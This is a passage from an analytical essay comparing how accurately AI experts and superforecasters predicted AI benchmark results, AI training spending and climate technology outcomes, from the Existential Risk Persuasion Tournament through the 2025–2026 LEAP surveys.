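Even 3.5 to 1 is a bit generous to the experts, because it's based on the event "a score at least this high", and nobody could have named that threshold before the score was known. A forecaster who was certain the score would be 99% would have given this event a probability of 100% and beaten everyone, despite being badly wrong. A fairer comparison is how much probability each group placed close to the actual score. If both forecasts were normal curves of the same width, the experts placed about 2.3 times as much there as the superforecasters.

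### The other AI questions

MMLU was one of four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute reported together. The others were MATH, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
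| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would be nearly conclusive if the questions were independent. But independence would also mean that the superforecasters had given the four results together a 1 in 32,000 chance, and the experts 1 in 500. It's much more likely that the four results were largely the same surprise. They all depend on how good language models became, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to be too low on every question.

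At the other extreme, if the four outcomes could only have happened together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of any one of them. A group could not consistently give all four a higher chance than its lowest figure in the table. Those lowest figures are 8.6% and 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably much closer to 3.7 to 1.

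All four results were higher, or in the Olympiad's case earlier, than both groups' medians, so the experts also underestimated progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of dangers from AI, draws on Steinhardt's contests to conclude instead that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. Steinhardt himself had given up that view in 2023.

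### All 38 questions

The experts' lead disappears across all resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

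Part of the reason is that many of the questions couldn't separate the groups. They were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so anyone who gave a low probability did well. Under a squared-error score, for example, a forecast of 3% is only 0.0008 worse than a forecast of 1% when the event doesn't happen. When an event does happen, a forecast of 7.2% is 0.30 worse than a forecast of 25%, a difference several hundred times as large.

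The same feature helped two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. On MMLU, however, predicting no change would have given 67.5%, more than 20 points too low.

The group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", but not that they beat a forecast that extended the trend. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and most people's MMLU forecasts were too low.

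The AI results don't settle whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extinction. The XPT's AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. FRI divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and found that the correlations between accuracy and views on the long-term risks were all close to zero. This doesn't quite rule out a link with accuracy on AI in particular, since most of the 38 questions were about other things, but the four overlapping AI questions provide little data to test for one.

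### Why did the experts do better?

Some of the experts' advantage came from keeping up with the news. They apparently knew about Minerva's MATH result when many superforecasters didn't, and there were similar cases on other questions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that some participants used such old data on computing prices that they predicted future prices above the current ones.

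The two groups must have disagreed about how long fast progress would last, because missing the news can't fully explain why the superforecasters did worse than the experts. The superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts sharply by the end of the tournament, yet still gave the actual result less than half the probability that the experts did. The experts' lead was largest on the Olympiad, where there was no recent gold medal for the superforecasters to miss.

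The experts' figure may rest on very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If nine experts answered the MMLU question and their median was 25%, that figure is one person's answer. The usual 95% confidence interval for the median of nine answers runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest, which could easily include 7.2%. With five answers, even the range from lowest to highest gives slightly less than 95% confidence. Still, the experts' lead on all four AI questions makes a fluke on MMLU less likely, even if many of the same people answered all four.

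It is harder to tell whether the superforecasters put in little effort. One participant recalled that only about a third of their group took part in discussions. But the superforecasters didn't fall behind the experts across all 38 questions, as they probably would have if they had generally been careless. They may have had less patience for AI than for other topics, particularly if they thought the field was mostly hype.

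The superforecasters may also have deferred to each other. During the tournament, the spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. One reader of the results, who had talked to superforecasters on other occasions, suspected groupthink, and thought they might sensibly learn to defer in tournaments where the other superforecasters are usually right. But people who share good evidence should also converge, and on MATH the superforecasters moved together towards the right answer.

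### Money

Both groups greatly underestimated how much AI companies would spend on training. Participants forecast how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for experts of all kinds (only five or six AI experts answered). The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in 2023 already cost about $60 million.

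The longer-range forecasts were stranger. For 2030, the participants who argued for low figures meant less than about $110 million. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million in 2024 to only about $300 million in 2050. Their range for annual growth was 6.4% to 11% and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%, whereas Hadshar quotes Epoch's range, based on past trends, as 34% to 91%.

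In explaining their forecasts, some teams said they thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and some expected technology companies to cut spending. One team argued that because Chinchilla had relied on more text and good text was running out, "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." That mistake is directly relevant to MMLU, because GPT-4's higher score seems to have come mostly from a bigger model and more data.

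Discussion seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts worse. According to a reader of the full tournament report, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked. The superforecasters raised theirs a little.

### Do experts just favour their own field?

Perhaps AI experts expect fast progress in AI because people generally expect fast progress in whatever they work on. The XPT's climate questions are a small test of this. Climate experts also expected more from the technology in their field than the superforecasters did, and on those questions the optimism made their forecasts less accurate.

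| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Climate experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. For hydrogen, the superforecasters' forecast was $3 too low, and the experts' was $4 too low.

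A general tendency among experts to expect more progress would explain much of this pattern, because their forecasts would look better than the superforecasters' only in fields that beat expectations. It is also consistent with the two groups being about equally accurate overall. Two climate questions and four overlapping AI questions are too few to establish such a tendency, and AI experts may have had better information as well. Still, the possibility weakens the case for trusting experts over superforecasters on the next technology, since much of the experts' success on MMLU could have come from a general optimism that happened to be right about AI.

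### Could they have seen it coming?

FRI found that a simple trend beat individual forecasters, which suggests trying one on MMLU. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. The most common kind is the logistic curve, on which the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by the same factor every year.

In July 2020, GPT-3 got 43.9% of answers right and 56.1% wrong, a ratio of 0.78. Two years later the record was 67.5%, a ratio of 2.08, so the ratio had grown by a factor of 2.65. At the same rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 (2.65 to the power of 1.25) over the two and a half years to the end of 2024. That would bring the ratio to about 7, which is a score of 88%.

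This calculation doesn't correct for guessing. If a quarter of a model's guesses are right, GPT-3 answered 25.2% of the questions without guessing and the 2022 record-holder answered 56.7%. The same steps applied to these figures predict 87.7% by the end of 2024. Guessing correctly on a quarter of the remaining 12.3% adds about 3 points, for a score of 91%.

The table shows both versions of the curve at each possible deadline for the XPT's question, along with Metaculus forecasters' medians from July 2022.

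| Date | Simple curve | Corrected for guessing | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2024 | 85% | 88% | 88% | 90.4% |
| End of 2024 | 88% | 91% | – | 92.3% |
| End of June 2025 | 90% | 93% | 93% | about 93% |

The curve was drawn in hindsight through only two points. A logistic curve can fit any two points exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate how far the next score might fall from the curve. Other choices were just as reasonable. Starting from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the actual record in 2020, lowers the end-of-2024 figures by three or four percentage points. Dating Chinchilla's score to March 2022, when DeepMind reported it, raises them by about as much. A forecaster could also have drawn a straight line, or expected flawed questions to limit scores.

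The Metaculus column is better evidence, because those forecasters didn't have hindsight. Their medians matched the guess-corrected curve for both dates. In 2022, it was reasonable to think a score close to the actual one was the most likely outcome, and some people did.

### Forecasts since 2025

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also says that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress." Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found no such bias in an older analysis that pooled Metaculus' questions about AI. The outcomes were spread evenly across the forecast ranges, as they should be for a calibrated crowd. More recent evidence is mixed and depends on who is forecasting.

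At the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks harder than MMLU by the end of the year. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, and half of them all expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

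| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3 raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%.)

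Two of the survey's medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The participants did much better than the XPT groups did on AI, but their task was easier because they were predicting one year ahead instead of two or more. They were also probably among the most optimistic people in the world about the speed of AI progress, so their success is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

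Epoch AI read the reasons participants gave for their Cybench forecasts, which missed by more than their forecasts for any other benchmark. Some participants hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought labs would hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The participants did worse on revenue than on the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. Like the XPT's forecasters three years earlier, they underestimated how fast the industry would grow.

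Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the closest successor to the XPT. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 forecast was therefore less than half the eventual best score, and a model had reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

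The miss looks less dramatic in problems solved than in percentages. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five. When the panel was asked, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Going from one to five is a big improvement for a single model, but five is only two more than the earlier models had solved together.

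In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a different measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Some participants may have answered after seeing that result, but the medians still allowed for less than half an hour of further progress.

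Both groups still seem to underestimate near-term progress, but the superforecasters are no longer clearly more sceptical than the experts. They expected models to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years before the experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. When LEAP asked in 2026 about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, assuming it came this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The order has reversed, although the dates aren't directly comparable because the definitions and the people differ.
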